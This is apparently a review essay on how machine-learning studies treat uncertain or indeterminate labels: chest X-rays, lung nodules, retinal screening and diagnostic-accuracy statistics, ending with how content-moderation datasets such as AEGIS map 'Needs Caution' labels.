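The reference standard also left out uncertainty. Three radiologists marked each finding as present, "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" or absent. Irvin and colleagues then counted the first two as positive and the last two as negative, and took a majority vote. They labelled the 500-study test set the same way, with five radiologists. A risk-coverage curve drawn from these labels would treat hesitant guesses as the truth, and could not show whether a model was unsure about the same cases as the radiologists. Forcing labels this way can also change which model looks best. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues,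 2025) found that model rankings on medical imaging benchmarks changed significantly when evaluations took confidence in the labels into account.

### A hedge has no fixed meaning

In later work on chest X-rays, labelling uncertain cases as negative did about as well as labelling them as positive for one finding, but much worse for another. In *More Than Positive and Negative*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) used MIMIC-CXR, another large public collection of X-rays and reports. They split the positive cases into typical ones, which reports described with words such as "severe" or "worsened", and atypical ones, described with words such as "mild" or "improved". They measured how well each model ranked the typical cases above the atypical ones.

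Dropping uncertain cases gave the lowest AUROC for consolidation, 0.748, compared with 0.768 for relabelling them as negative and 0.772 for relabelling them as positive. For edema, dropping them and relabelling them as positive both gave 0.637, while relabelling them as negative gave 0.557, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Peng and colleagues suggest that most reports that hedge about edema describe cases where it is likely, as Irvin and colleagues had suspected.

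The researchers' own method labels uncertain cases positive but softens the penalty for disagreeing with that label. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to "positive", and it grows steeply as *p* approaches zero. They replaced the curve with a straight line below *p* = 0.3. A model that gives an uncertain case a probability of 0.01 then receives a penalty of 2.2 instead of 4.6, so one doubtful label has less influence on training.

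They applied the same softening to ordinary positives, which would confound a simple comparison with dropping. But they also trained a version that softened the positives and dropped the uncertain cases. Compared with that version, keeping the uncertain cases raised the score from 0.773 to 0.804 for consolidation and from 0.643 to 0.666 for edema. This is good evidence that dropping uncertain cases loses information, although each method was run only three times and the versions were chosen on the same data used to score them. The test contained only positive cases, so it does not show when a model should abstain.

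The number of uncertain labels also depends on the software that labels the reports. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Image Labels On-the-Fly for Training Robust Classification Models*, report that one labelling program marked cardiomegaly uncertain 11,899 times in MIMIC-CXR and another did so 6,235 times. Both marked pneumonia uncertain more often than positive. Radiologists differ too, and *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, warns that more conservative readers may choose "uncertain" even when a finding is likely.

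When the test labels also come from reports, the policy for uncertain labels changes what the model has to predict. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, counted uncertain labels as positive in their main analysis and as negative in a second one. Their 1,349 test studies contained 45 positive cases of edema under the first policy and 20 under the second, so 25 of the 45 had uncertain labels.

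### Nodules in the middle of the scale

Lung-nodule researchers still disagree about whether to drop nodules that radiologists rate as indeterminate (3 on the LIDC-IDRI malignancy scale) or count them as benign. Tripodi and colleagues drop them, which leaves 809 nodules. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) excludes nodules with a median rating of 3 from pretraining because they "could not be reliably classified", but its main training set includes cases confirmed by biopsy, surgery or follow-up. *M3Net* (2026) keeps every nodule and labels those with an average rating of 3 or less as benign, which gives 1,992 benign and 633 malignant nodules.

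Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful learning with sure data for lung nodule diagnosis*, tested how this choice affects predictions of real cancer. From the solid LIDC-IDRI nodules, they removed those on which the radiologists' ratings varied widely, so the remaining middle scores mostly reflected shared doubt rather than disagreement. Of the 686 nodules left, 338 had an average score of about 3. The researchers trained three versions of the same network, one with these nodules dropped, one with them labelled benign and one with them labelled malignant. They tested each version on 330 nodules from a Shanghai hospital, half of them cancers, with diagnoses confirmed by surgery.

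| Treatment of nodules averaging 3 | Malignant share of training data | Cancers flagged | Benign nodules cleared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 46% | 89.1% | 31.5% | 0.707 |
| Called benign | 23% | 80.0% | 52.7% | 0.713 |
| Called malignant | 72% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.671 |

A model trained without the middle nodules and one trained with them labelled benign gave almost the same ranking, but made very different decisions at the usual cut-off of 0.5. The choice of training data mainly moved the predicted probabilities up or down. A developer who looked only at AUROC would see little reason to prefer either model, yet under Chow's rule the two could abstain on quite different patients. Recalibration could correct the shift, but only with outcomes from patients like those the model will be used on.

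The figures for benign nodules probably look worse than they would in routine screening. Every nodule in the test set had looked suspicious enough to be surgically removed, so the benign ones were unusually suspicious. The model trained without the middle-rated nodules scored 0.905 on LIDC-IDRI nodules filtered in the same way, but 0.707 on the Shanghai nodules. Some of that drop comes from the change of hospital and patients, and some from testing against surgical results instead of radiologists' opinions.

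Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on all 686 nodules to predict the average rating instead of a yes-or-no label. It reached an AUROC of 0.748 on the surgical cases, higher than under any policy in the table, but the results varied by about 0.06 between the five rounds of testing. Any improvement may not come only from the middle nodules, because the ratings also distinguish a 4 from a 5.

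### A model with its own "unsure" range

In *Learning with Unsure Data for Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019) kept the nodules that earlier studies had excluded and labelled them "unsure", a third class alongside benign and malignant. They used the same cut-offs as *AutoRad-Lung*, 2.5 and 3.5. An ordinary three-class network treats these classes as unrelated categories. Wu and colleagues instead used an ordinal model, which builds in the position of "unsure" between the other two.

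The network gives each image a single score *f*, which rises with suspicion. Two thresholds, *a* and *b*, divide the scale. With σ for the logistic function,

P(benign) = σ(*a* − *f*),

P(unsure) = σ(*b* − *f*) − σ(*a* − *f*),

P(malignant) = 1 − σ(*b* − *f*).

If *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, a nodule with a score of 0 gets probabilities of 27% for "benign", 46% for "unsure" and 27% for "malignant". With a score of 2, these become 5%, 22% and 73%. In use, the model outputs "benign" for scores below *a*, "malignant" for scores above *b* and "unsure" in between. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the network, so the width of the unsure range depends largely on how often radiologists gave middling ratings, whereas Chow's rule would set it by the penalty for abstaining.

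Wu and colleagues added cost weights to counteract the model's tendency to predict the most common class, which is often "unsure". They also added a setting that lowers both thresholds, so that the model calls more cases malignant and fewer benign.

They applied the same design to brain scans from ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease. Healthy people formed one end of the scale, patients with Alzheimer's the other, and people with mild cognitive impairment the "unsure" middle. But mild cognitive impairment is itself a diagnosis, so the doctors had not declined to judge these patients. Nobody yet knew which of them would go on to develop Alzheimer's.

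#### Does keeping unsure cases help on clear ones?

The researchers compared their full model with a two-class model trained without the unsure cases, and tested both on clear cases only. The full model had a higher macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall and gives each class equal weight. It scored 84.95 against 79.13 on the brain scans, and 88.92 against 88.54 on the nodules.

Both gains look smaller when counted in cases. The reported percentages imply that the brain-scan comparison covered 14 patients with Alzheimer's and 20 healthy people. Both models classified 19 of the 20 healthy people correctly, and the full model recognised ten of the 14 patients, two more than the two-class model.

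The full model classified 307 of the 346 nodules correctly, and the two-class model 308. The full model caught seven more malignant nodules but misclassified eight more benign ones. It had cost weights and a setting that shifts the thresholds towards "malignant", both of which the two-class model lacked. That setting would produce both effects, so the comparison can't show whether the network learned anything about the clear cases from the unsure ones.

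The full model also answered every case in this comparison, since its "benign" and "malignant" predictions add up to all 346. Its "unsure" option therefore played no part, much as in CheXpert.

#### The price of the unsure range

With the unsure option switched on, the version with cost weights labelled 446 of 663 test nodules unsure, although the radiologists' averages put only 317 in that class. It recognised just 57 of the 218 benign nodules (26% recall), but 89% of its benign labels were correct. The version that also shifts the thresholds recognised 24% of benign nodules, whereas the same design had recognised 85% without the unsure option.

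An ordinary three-class network recognised 48% of the benign nodules, but its macro-F1 was lower (65.6 versus 71.5). On the brain scans, the cost-weighted version identified one of the 20 healthy people.

If "unsure" leads to another scan, most patients with benign nodules would be sent for one. That may be acceptable if missing a cancer is harmful enough, but the study did not set a penalty for abstention, so we can't judge from its scores whether the extra scans would be worthwhile. A model trained on many middling ratings can learn to abstain too much, which is the opposite of the failure that deleting those ratings might cause.

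#### What the motivating experiment tested

Wu and colleagues argue that excluding unsure cases from training leads to wrong predictions on them, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of exclusion. They report that a two-class model was right on 83% of 24 clear brain scans but only about 61% of 51 scans from people with mild cognitive impairment. By their description, the model's training classes included such patients, labelled positive if they later developed Alzheimer's and negative if they did not. The experiment therefore shows that these patients are hard to classify even when a model has been trained on such cases. Isolating the effect of dropping them would require training a second model without them and comparing the two on the same patients.

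### Labels decided by a coin flip

Few studies have asked whether a label policy makes a model unsure about the same cases as experts. Manzo and Ive (2025) come closest in *Hesitation is defeat?*. They trained BERT, a language model, to predict from MIMIC-CXR radiology reports whether a patient had edema. A rule-based program had marked 20% of the training reports as uncertain. The researchers relabelled these reports all as positive, all as negative, or each at random.

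They then compared the entropy of the model's predictions with the program's "uncertain" label. To get a steadier estimate, they ran the model ten times on each report with random parts of the network switched off and averaged the probabilities.

| Mapping of uncertain reports | Correlation of entropy with "uncertain" label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | 88.7% |
| All positive | 0.03 | 98.2% |
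| All negative | 0.02 | 96.8% |

The more accurate models reflected almost none of the uncertainty in the reports. Someone who chose a policy for uncertain cases by accuracy alone would pick one that trained the model to make confident predictions on cases where the reports hedged.

However, the contrast comes partly from how the labels were assigned. If a fifth of them are random, even a perfect reader of the reports can expect to match only half of that fifth, for an accuracy of 80% + 10% = 90%. The model with random labels came close to that limit, so its lower score doesn't mean that it was worse at interpreting the reports. The high correlation has a similar explanation. The program finds uncertain reports by their wording, and the model processes the same words. It therefore learns to give phrases such as "cannot be excluded" a probability near 0.5 if they are labelled positive half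 the time, and near 1 if they are always labelled positive.

An image contains no such phrases. Shahid and Iqbal's model reached an AUROC of 0.979 from the full report text, but 0.694 from two X-rays. A policy that works on text might therefore help a model much less when it has to recognise doubtful cases from the image.

Manzo and Ive studied only one finding and used software to measure human doubt. Some of the model's apparent errors were the software's mistakes. A second labelling program marked reports as uncertain about edema when they plainly stated there was none, apparently because they also called the heart size "borderline". The study did not test dropping the uncertain reports, so it cannot show how a model trained only on confident labels would handle hedged language.

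A probability of 0.5 may not be the right one either. Suppose 80% of patients with "possible edema" do have it, and the penalty for abstaining is a quarter of the penalty for an error. Under Chow's rule, the model should answer. A model trained to predict 0.5 for these patients would wrongly abstain, even though its prediction matches the label "uncertain" well.

### Training on recorded doubt

More recent imaging studies try to use the strength of an expert's doubt by training on soft labels, which give the model a target probability instead of a yes or no. In *Confidence-Based Annotation Of Brain Tumours In Ultrasound* (2025), a network learned to outline tumours from either a neuroradiologist's sharp boundaries or annotations that recorded confidence. The confidence annotations gave better calibration in every round of testing and better Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between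 the stated probability and the outcome. The study compared them with forced labels, so it doesn't show how well dropping the doubtful regions would have worked. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) instead uses soft labels to train a separate set of models that estimates how ambiguous a case is.

Chest X-ray reports express more degrees of doubt than a single "uncertain" label can record. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, sort radiologists' phrases into seven levels, from definitely negative to definitely positive. The middle level becomes a target of 0.5, and the next two levels up become 0.71 and 0.92. They report better performance than existing methods for noisy labels.

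The method sets these numbers by formula, without checking how often each phrase turns out to be right, so the targets may not suit Chow's rule. Definite findings get a target of 1.125, which is impossible as a probability and is meant to strengthen the training signal. If all the labels on a group of similar images are definite and more than 90% are positive, the average target exceeds 1, and training pushes the model towards complete certainty. The method can therefore create overconfidence in definite cases, even though it preserves doubt in hedged ones.

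*GreenRFM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct recent comparison between dropping uncertain labels and other ways of treating them. The study used a language model to sort findings in CT reports into present, absent and uncertain, then trained an image network under five treatments of the uncertain labels. AUROC stayed between 0.860 and 0.871. Compared with dropping the uncertain labels, weighting labels by confidence raised AUROC by 0.009 and reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and the observed frequency by 0.03. It also raised specificity by 0.014 at a setting that caught 95% of positive cases. These differences are small, though the better calibration would matter most for abstention.

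Assigning definite values to the uncertain labels reduced performance more than dropping them did. In a separate stress test with a baseline AUROC of 0.856, AUROC fell to 0.828 when the researchers mapped all uncertain labels to negative, 0.785 when they mapped them to positive and 0.770 when they assigned them at random. Random assignment gave the lowest AUROC here, although it had given Manzo and Ive their best match with recorded doubt.

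However, many of those labels were not expert refusals. A radiologist reread 565 samples and considered 82 positive that the language model had marked as uncertain. For example, a report might name a "renal cyst" without using the term "low-density lesion", the finding being labelled. Dropping such a label discards a firm judgment that the model failed to recognise.

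## How do excluded cases distort medical test results and clinical use?

Researchers usually score a diagnostic model against a reference standard, the best available judgment of who has the disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Patients the experts could not classify fit into neither group, so most studies leave them out, but clinics still see such patients and have to decide what to do with them.

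### Borderline cases that never reach the score

Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, tested commercial software on 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye (the fundus) from Seoul National University Hospital. Three retina specialists separately labelled each photograph for three diseases. If they disagreed, they looked again after seeing one another's answers, and any remaining disagreement went to a senior ophthalmologist. When the senior ophthalmologist could not decide either, typically because the signs were too borderline, the researchers excluded the photograph from the analysis of that disease.

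The table shows how many photographs they lost this way. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The last column is a worst case calculated from the study's counts. It assumes that every excluded photograph showed the disease and that the software missed it.

| Disease | Agreement among specialists | Indeterminate, excluded | Positive, kept | Software's sensitivity | Worst case |
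|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.66 | 131 | 949 | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.90 | 47 | 538 | 93.1% | 85.6% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 0.97 | 23 | 329 | 99.4% | 92.9% |

The true figures are probably much closer to the reported ones, since some of the excluded eyes must have been healthy. But the software gives a yes or no for every photograph, so in routine use it would have answered on all 131 images that a senior ophthalmologist could not classify. The study does not measure how accurate those answers would be.

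The researchers also removed 95 photographs with wasted patches of retina from the macular degeneration analysis. Their definition of the disease did not cover such patches, and they could not consistently tell from the available labels which patches were caused by the disease and which were other scars. The 95 therefore include both cases outside the software's task and cases the researchers could not classify.

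*Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media* finds the same mixture of exclusions in research on ear infections. Besides the study with 152 exclusions for various reasons, it describes one that left out poor images, ears that had undergone surgery and ears with several suspected diseases, without separately counting exclusions for uncertainty. The review concludes that nobody yet knows how often developers exclude uncertain cases, or how much harm this does.

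Even when a study counts indeterminate cases separately, few refusals do not mean the cases were easy, because doctors may give definite answers and still contradict one another. In another study that the review covers, four ear specialists assessed the same 204 cases, and only six (3%) were indeterminate, yet all four specialists agreed on just 57% of the rest.

Many papers do not explain what happened to such cases. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* checked 114 accuracy studies in *European Radiology* and found that fewer than a fifth reported how they handled indeterminate results.

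### One model with four different scores

Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have an eye disease. For 200 patients the photograph is ungradable, meaning that nobody can judge the disease from it, and 30 of these 200 have the disease. Among the other 800, the model catches 63 of the 70 diseased patients and clears 657 of the 730 healthy ones. A three-by-two table shows all of them:

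| Result | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 73 |
| Ungradable | 30 | 170 |
| Negative | 7 | 657 |

The usual two-by-two table leaves out the middle row. The model's scores depend on what the researchers do with that row.

| Treatment of ungradable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 90% | 90% |
| Count them as negative | 63% | 92% |
| Count them as positive and refer them all | 93% | 73% |
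| Count them as wrong either way | 63% | 73% |

Referring all 200 ungradable patients raises the number of referrals from 136 to 336 and finds 30 more patients with the disease. Only 15% of the ungradable patients have the disease, compared with nearly half of those the model flags. Whether the extra visits are worthwhile depends on the cost of a visit and the harm of a missed case, which is the same trade-off that Chow's rule makes for abstention.

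Published averages combine studies that handle ungradable images differently. Luo and Wang (2026), in *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, pooled 14 studies of software for detecting macular degeneration and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 93%. Most of the studies excluded ungradable images, one counted them as needing referral, and one made them a separate class. Luo and Wang found no significant difference between these approaches, but so few studies did anything other than exclude the images that the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

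Some reviewers exclude such images on purpose. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* (2023) did so because including them might misrepresent the software's performance. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring how well software reads good photographs, but the results do not show how many of a clinic's diseased patients the software will find.

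### Intention to diagnose

The "intention to diagnose" rule counts an ungradable patient as a false negative if they turn out to have the disease and as a false positive if not. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends it as a conservative way to avoid overstating accuracy. No clinic could produce all these errors with one policy, because it would have to send home the ungradable patients who have the disease and refer those who don't. The rule therefore gives separate worst cases for sensitivity and specificity.

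In the doctoral thesis *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, Schütz (2013) applied the intention-to-diagnose approach to CT scans of the heart's arteries. All the studies used conventional angiography, an invasive X-ray examination, as the reference standard. Of 120 eligible studies, only 26, with 2,298 patients, reported enough data to build tables both with and without the unreadable scans. Counting those scans lowered pooled sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7%. The positive likelihood ratio fell from 9.1 to 4.4, so a positive result raised the odds of disease about half as much as the usual analysis suggested.

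The effect can be larger when many scans are unreadable. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025) examined 285 arteries in candidates for a heart valve replacement, and 78 of them could not be evaluated. Including those arteries lowered accuracy from 87% to 66% and the share of positive results that were correct from 56% to 27%. The share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95%, so a negative scan was still as reliable, but fewer arteries could get one.

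Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, objected that intention to diagnose makes tests look worse than they are. Excluding unreadable scans leaves sensitivity and specificity unbiased if, among patients with the same disease status, the chance of an unreadable scan does not depend on what the test would have shown. The readable scans are then a fair sample of each group. In simulations with a tenth of results missing in this way, intention to diagnose understated both figures by about 12% of their true value. When they reanalysed the 26 heart studies with a model that treats unreadable scans as missing data, sensitivity was 98.0% and specificity was 87.5%, compared with 91.7% and 76.2% under intention to diagnose.

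Their simulations were built on this condition, so the results are not evidence that real scans meet it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that unreadable results are especially common where arteries are calcified. If forced readings of calcified arteries would also be wrong more often, the readable scans are an easier sample, and excluding the unreadable ones makes the test look more accurate than it is.

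The two sides are also partly measuring different things. In the worked example, Ma and colleagues' condition would mean that the model could have caught 27 of the 30 ungradable diseased patients if their photographs had been readable. The 90% sensitivity would then correctly describe how well the model reads good photographs. But those 30 patients would still have left without a result, and the test would still have identified 63% of diseased patients. A clinic planning a screening programme needs the 63% figure and also has to decide how to handle the middle row.

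*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) reviews the distinction between uninterpretable and intermediate results. An uninterpretable result, such as a blurred scan, is invalid and resembles a missing value. An intermediate result is valid but lies between clearly positive and clearly negative. Removing intermediate results tends to overstate accuracy because it leaves only patients who plainly have the disease or plainly do not. Ma and colleagues' defence of exclusion therefore applies better to a blurred photograph than to the borderline eyes in Seoul, which were excluded because they were hard to judge.

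### Refusal depends on who looks

*The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers* (Ong’ang’o, Mashedi and colleagues, 2023) compared three levels of graders at two Kenyan hospitals. Nurses and clinical officers with basic training in screening graded photographs of patients' eyes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. A county ophthalmologist then graded the same photographs independently, and a national retina specialist supplied the reference standard.

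The specialist called 105 of 609 images ungradable. The first-level graders graded 46 of those 105 and found no retinopathy in 34. The county ophthalmologist also graded some of the 105 and found no retinopathy in 12.

The researchers excluded images the specialist could not grade before calculating accuracy, so those 34 all-clears do not affect the first-level graders' results. The specialist may have been too strict, or the first-level graders may have seen no damage because they could not see the retina properly. The second possibility is worrying because even on gradable images they caught only 24 of 46 sight-threatening cases. The hospitals referred patients with ungradable images to an ophthalmologist, but the study does not report the findings. A dataset built from the first-level grades would label those 34 images "no disease", while one built from the specialist's grades would record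 refusals.

Graders who are more alike also disagree about which images are gradable. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* (2021) compares its two graders, both ophthalmology fellows, with retina specialists in earlier studies. The specialists' kappa for gradability was mostly around 0.6, lower than the agreement on macular degeneration in Seoul.

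Researchers handle such disagreements differently. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) counted an image as ungradable if the two quality graders disagreed about it. *Deep Learning Fundus Image Analysis for Diabetic Retinopathy and Macular Edema Grading* (2019) left out any image on which graders disagreed. The same doubtful photograph would therefore be recorded as a refusal in the first study but be missing from the second.

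The images that people cannot grade also differ from those that software cannot grade. In *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* (2025), a small study in Oslo, two patients had images that neither the human graders nor the software could grade. Three more had images that only the humans could not grade, and two had images that only the software could not grade. The researchers excluded all seven patients, including the five for whom passing the images from one to the other might have helped.

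### Poor photographs in working clinics

Diabetic eye screening has the most evidence on what happens when models are given poor images outside the laboratory. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues, 2023) cites a large field study in Thailand in which the system caught 91.4% of vision-threatening cases. That figure measures how well the system detected disease, not how the clinics coped with photographs it could not use.

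Kemp and colleagues tested their software in a mobile screening programme in Dominica, where it graded every image regardless of quality. A trained human grader found 52 of 587 patients ungradable in both eyes, and the study's rules counted these patients as needing referral. Judging by the study's counts, the software reported signs of disease in 32 of them and no signs in the other 20. Excluding these patients raised the software's sensitivity from 77.5% to 81.4%.

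In normal use the software prompts the operator to retake a poor photograph, but the researchers did not use that function, so that the software would not influence the grader. Some of the 20 might otherwise have got a better picture. A retake does not help everyone, because, as Kemp and colleagues point out, a cataract or a damaged cornea may cause the poor image. These patients need an eye doctor in any case.

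Screening software can accept eyes that human graders consider ungradable. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), a study in Indian public clinics, human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of the 50 had cataracts. The software rejected only four eyes, none of them with a cataract, and accepted 92% of the eyes the graders had refused.

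Another system in India had the opposite problem and rejected photographs that people could read. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) reviewed one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites that used Google's software. The software rejected 947 as ungradable for retinopathy, while human graders rejected 596, so the graders could read at least 351 of the photographs the software rejected. The software flagged 489 patients for sight-threatening disease. If a clinic also sent every patient with a rejected photograph to a specialist, these referrals would outnumber those for suspected sight-threatening disease by about two to one.

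#### What happened in Navarre

Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025), in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, followed an AI screening system through more than three years of routine use at a hospital in Navarre, Spain. General practitioners reviewed each patient's images and the software's recommendation, then decided whether to refer the patient to an ophthalmologist. The software recommended referral if it detected more than mild retinopathy or judged the central image ungradable.

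The share of patients whose images it judged ungradable rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, possibly because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and fell to 7% by 2023. At the peak it recommended referring 35% of patients. The GPs responded by relaxing their standards and looking for signs of disease in images they would previously have called ungradable, rather than by referring more patients. Pinto and colleagues regard this as a normal adaptation that spared the ophthalmologists excess work.

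So the GPs also applied different standards for refusal in different years. A model trained on their 2019 decisions would have learned to reject photographs that the same doctors accepted in 2021. The records do not show whether the relaxed standard caused the doctors to miss disease.

Pinto and colleagues also calculated that the software working without the GPs would have referred 26.9% of patients instead of 14.6%, or 1.84 times as many. This would have given ophthalmologists more work, but doctors overall would have done less than a quarter as many image reviews, because no GP would have checked the patients the software cleared.

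The researchers consider this safe because the software caught every sight-threatening case that a GP referred. But if the GP and the software both cleared a patient, the images normally got no further review. Any disease that both missed would therefore be absent from the comparison, which is another instance of the selective labels problem.

#### Small numbers of diseased patients

Exclusions matter most when a study has few diseased patients. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), a study in Liberia, excluded 159 of 1,357 participants because neither eye was gradable. Among the rest, the software detected 10 of the 11 people with retinopathy that needed referral, a sensitivity of 91%. The share of excluded participants with such disease is unknown, but if it were only 5%, there would be about eight more cases, and a programme that sent ungradable patients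 home would find 10 of 19, or 53%.

### What a gradability model can and cannot catch

Developers often deal with poor images by training a second model that judges only whether a photograph is good enough to grade. The system in Navarre includes such a model, for which the developers labelled more than 17,000 photographs under expert supervision. A photograph was gradable if a viewer could locate small haemorrhages in it, and the criteria were focus, clarity, artifacts, visibility of the central retina and whether at least 80% of the expected area was usable.

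A gradability model needs no record of diagnostic doubt, and some of the defects it detects are easy to fix. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy* (2018) found that 17.8% of retinal images were ungradable on average when patients' pupils were not dilated, compared with 6.1% when they were. If the model runs during the visit, it can prompt the nurse to dilate the pupils with eye drops or take another picture.

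The model's measured performance depends on whose refusals serve as the reference. Pinto and colleagues first tested their model on a public dataset, where it caught every ungradable image but also rejected 38% of the gradable ones. On a second dataset, designed for measuring image quality, it caught 87% of the ungradable images and rejected 14% of the gradable ones. On photographs from their own hospital, it caught only about half of the eyes that at least two of three ophthalmologists had called ungradable. There were only 15 such eyes, so the true share could be anywhere from 27% to 80%.

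Poor image quality does not always prevent a diagnosis. If a single haemorrhage is visible in a blurred photograph, the patient needs referral for disease. The Navarre system therefore runs its disease model on every image, including those the gradability model has rejected.

None of the quality criteria would exclude a sharp photograph of borderline disease. In the Seoul study, the typical excluded image was hard to classify because the signs in the eye were faint or ambiguous, rather than because of poor image quality. A gradability model trained on focus and visible area would probably accept such an image and pass it on. Making that model stricter would reject more blurred photographs but not the borderline ones.

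The disease model has to identify borderline cases through its own probability estimate. The Navarre system recommends referral once its calibrated probability of referable disease exceeds 10%, so a patient with a doubtful eye can be referred to an ophthalmologist without a separate "cannot tell" output. It then rescales the probability so that users see 10% as a score of 0.5 and 55% as 0.75. This makes the recommendation easier to follow, but a doctor who mistook the score for a probability would greatly overestimate the risk near the threshold.

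A low threshold only works if the model's probabilities are accurate for borderline eyes. Their accuracy depends on how developers treated uncertain cases in training, and it cannot be checked on a test set that excludes those eyes. Developers can instead train a model to predict difficulty directly. The otitis media review describes one study whose model predicted both the diagnosis and how hard the case was to diagnose. This approach requires doctors to record difficulty when they label a case, because image-quality labels do not include that judgment.

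## In content moderation, what becomes of "unsure", and do models escalate the right cases?

A contested post may have no correct answer, unlike a borderline eye photograph, where the patient either has the disease or does not, even if no specialist can tell from the image. Annotators who judge whether a post or a chatbot's reply breaks a rule sometimes lack context, such as the message it was answering. The policy may also not settle the case, or people with different values may read the same words differently. More evidence about the post will not solve the last two problems.

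### Why annotators disagree about safety

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement over safety labels to three sources. An operational failure means an annotator misunderstood or misapplied the task, and the remedy is better training. Policy ambiguity means the policy's wording leaves room for interpretation. For example, a ban on "offensive language" may leave unclear whether a teacher can quote it. Value pluralism means people hold different views of what is harmful, so someone has to decide whose view counts. The researchers acknowledge that the last two overlap, because clarifying a vague rule often means taking a side.

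They looked for all three in DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. A language model marked which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as the user asking for advice. For each rater, the researchers then fitted a short set of rules that predicted "safe" or "unsafe" from these concepts, and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

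Some annotators rated harmless replies unsafe because the user had been abusive, although the task was to judge only the reply. Oesterling and colleagues count this as operational failure. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, neither of which the policy clearly covered. Ratings also differed between groups. When a user argued that the Earth was flat and the chatbot replied warmly before changing the subject, Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

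The method infers these reasons from labels alone, so it cannot confirm them. An annotator who marks down a friendly reply to an abusive user may have misread the instructions or think friendliness was the wrong response. The fitted rules also output only "safe" or "unsafe", so they can help explain why annotators disagreed, but not why an annotator could not answer.

### How "Needs Caution" became "safe"

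NVIDIA gave its annotators a way to decline. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 26,000 prompts and conversations with language models, which 12 annotators sorted into risk categories. NVIDIA instructed them to choose "Needs Caution" if they were not sure whether a text was toxic, or if they had too little context. The example was "Off-course you want to hurt me!", which could be an accusation, a joke or a line from a story.

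The policy text that the researchers gave their models applies "Needs Caution" both to text that cannot be considered safe on the information provided and to text that is toxic, immoral or against social norms in general. The label can therefore record either an expert refusal or a definite judgment that something is mildly bad. It accounts for 3,461 entries in the dataset's category counts, about 13% of the total.

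Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta. The "defensive" version learned to treat "Needs Caution" as unsafe, and the "permissive" version as safe. CheXpert's developers similarly mapped uncertain X-ray findings to positive or negative.

The successor dataset, *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), has 34,248 samples. The researchers again let unsure annotators choose "Needs Caution", but they mapped it to "safe" in every experiment they reported and left the defensive version to future work. They kept the category in the data so that each developer can choose a mapping that suits their product. For example, a chatbot for gamers can tolerate more dark humour than one for business users.

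Suppose two of three annotators choose "Needs Caution" and the third says "unsafe". Under the permissive mapping, the model receives the same "safe" label as for a conversation that all three found harmless. The mapping can also cause the reply to be labeled safe without a separate review, because the pipeline labels both the prompt and the reply safe if the annotators' verdict on the conversation is "safe". A jury of three language models judges the reply separately only if the verdict is "unsafe", and each model must choose between "safe" and "unsafe".

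Other developers give their models a middle category to predict. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen3Guard, a family of moderation models covering 119 languages, as sorting content into three levels of severity: "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". A severity level is different from a refusal, because a model or a person can be certain that a post is controversial. A platform that sent every "controversial" post to reviewers would still need to check whether those were the posts it could not settle automatically.

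### What a share of raters leaves out

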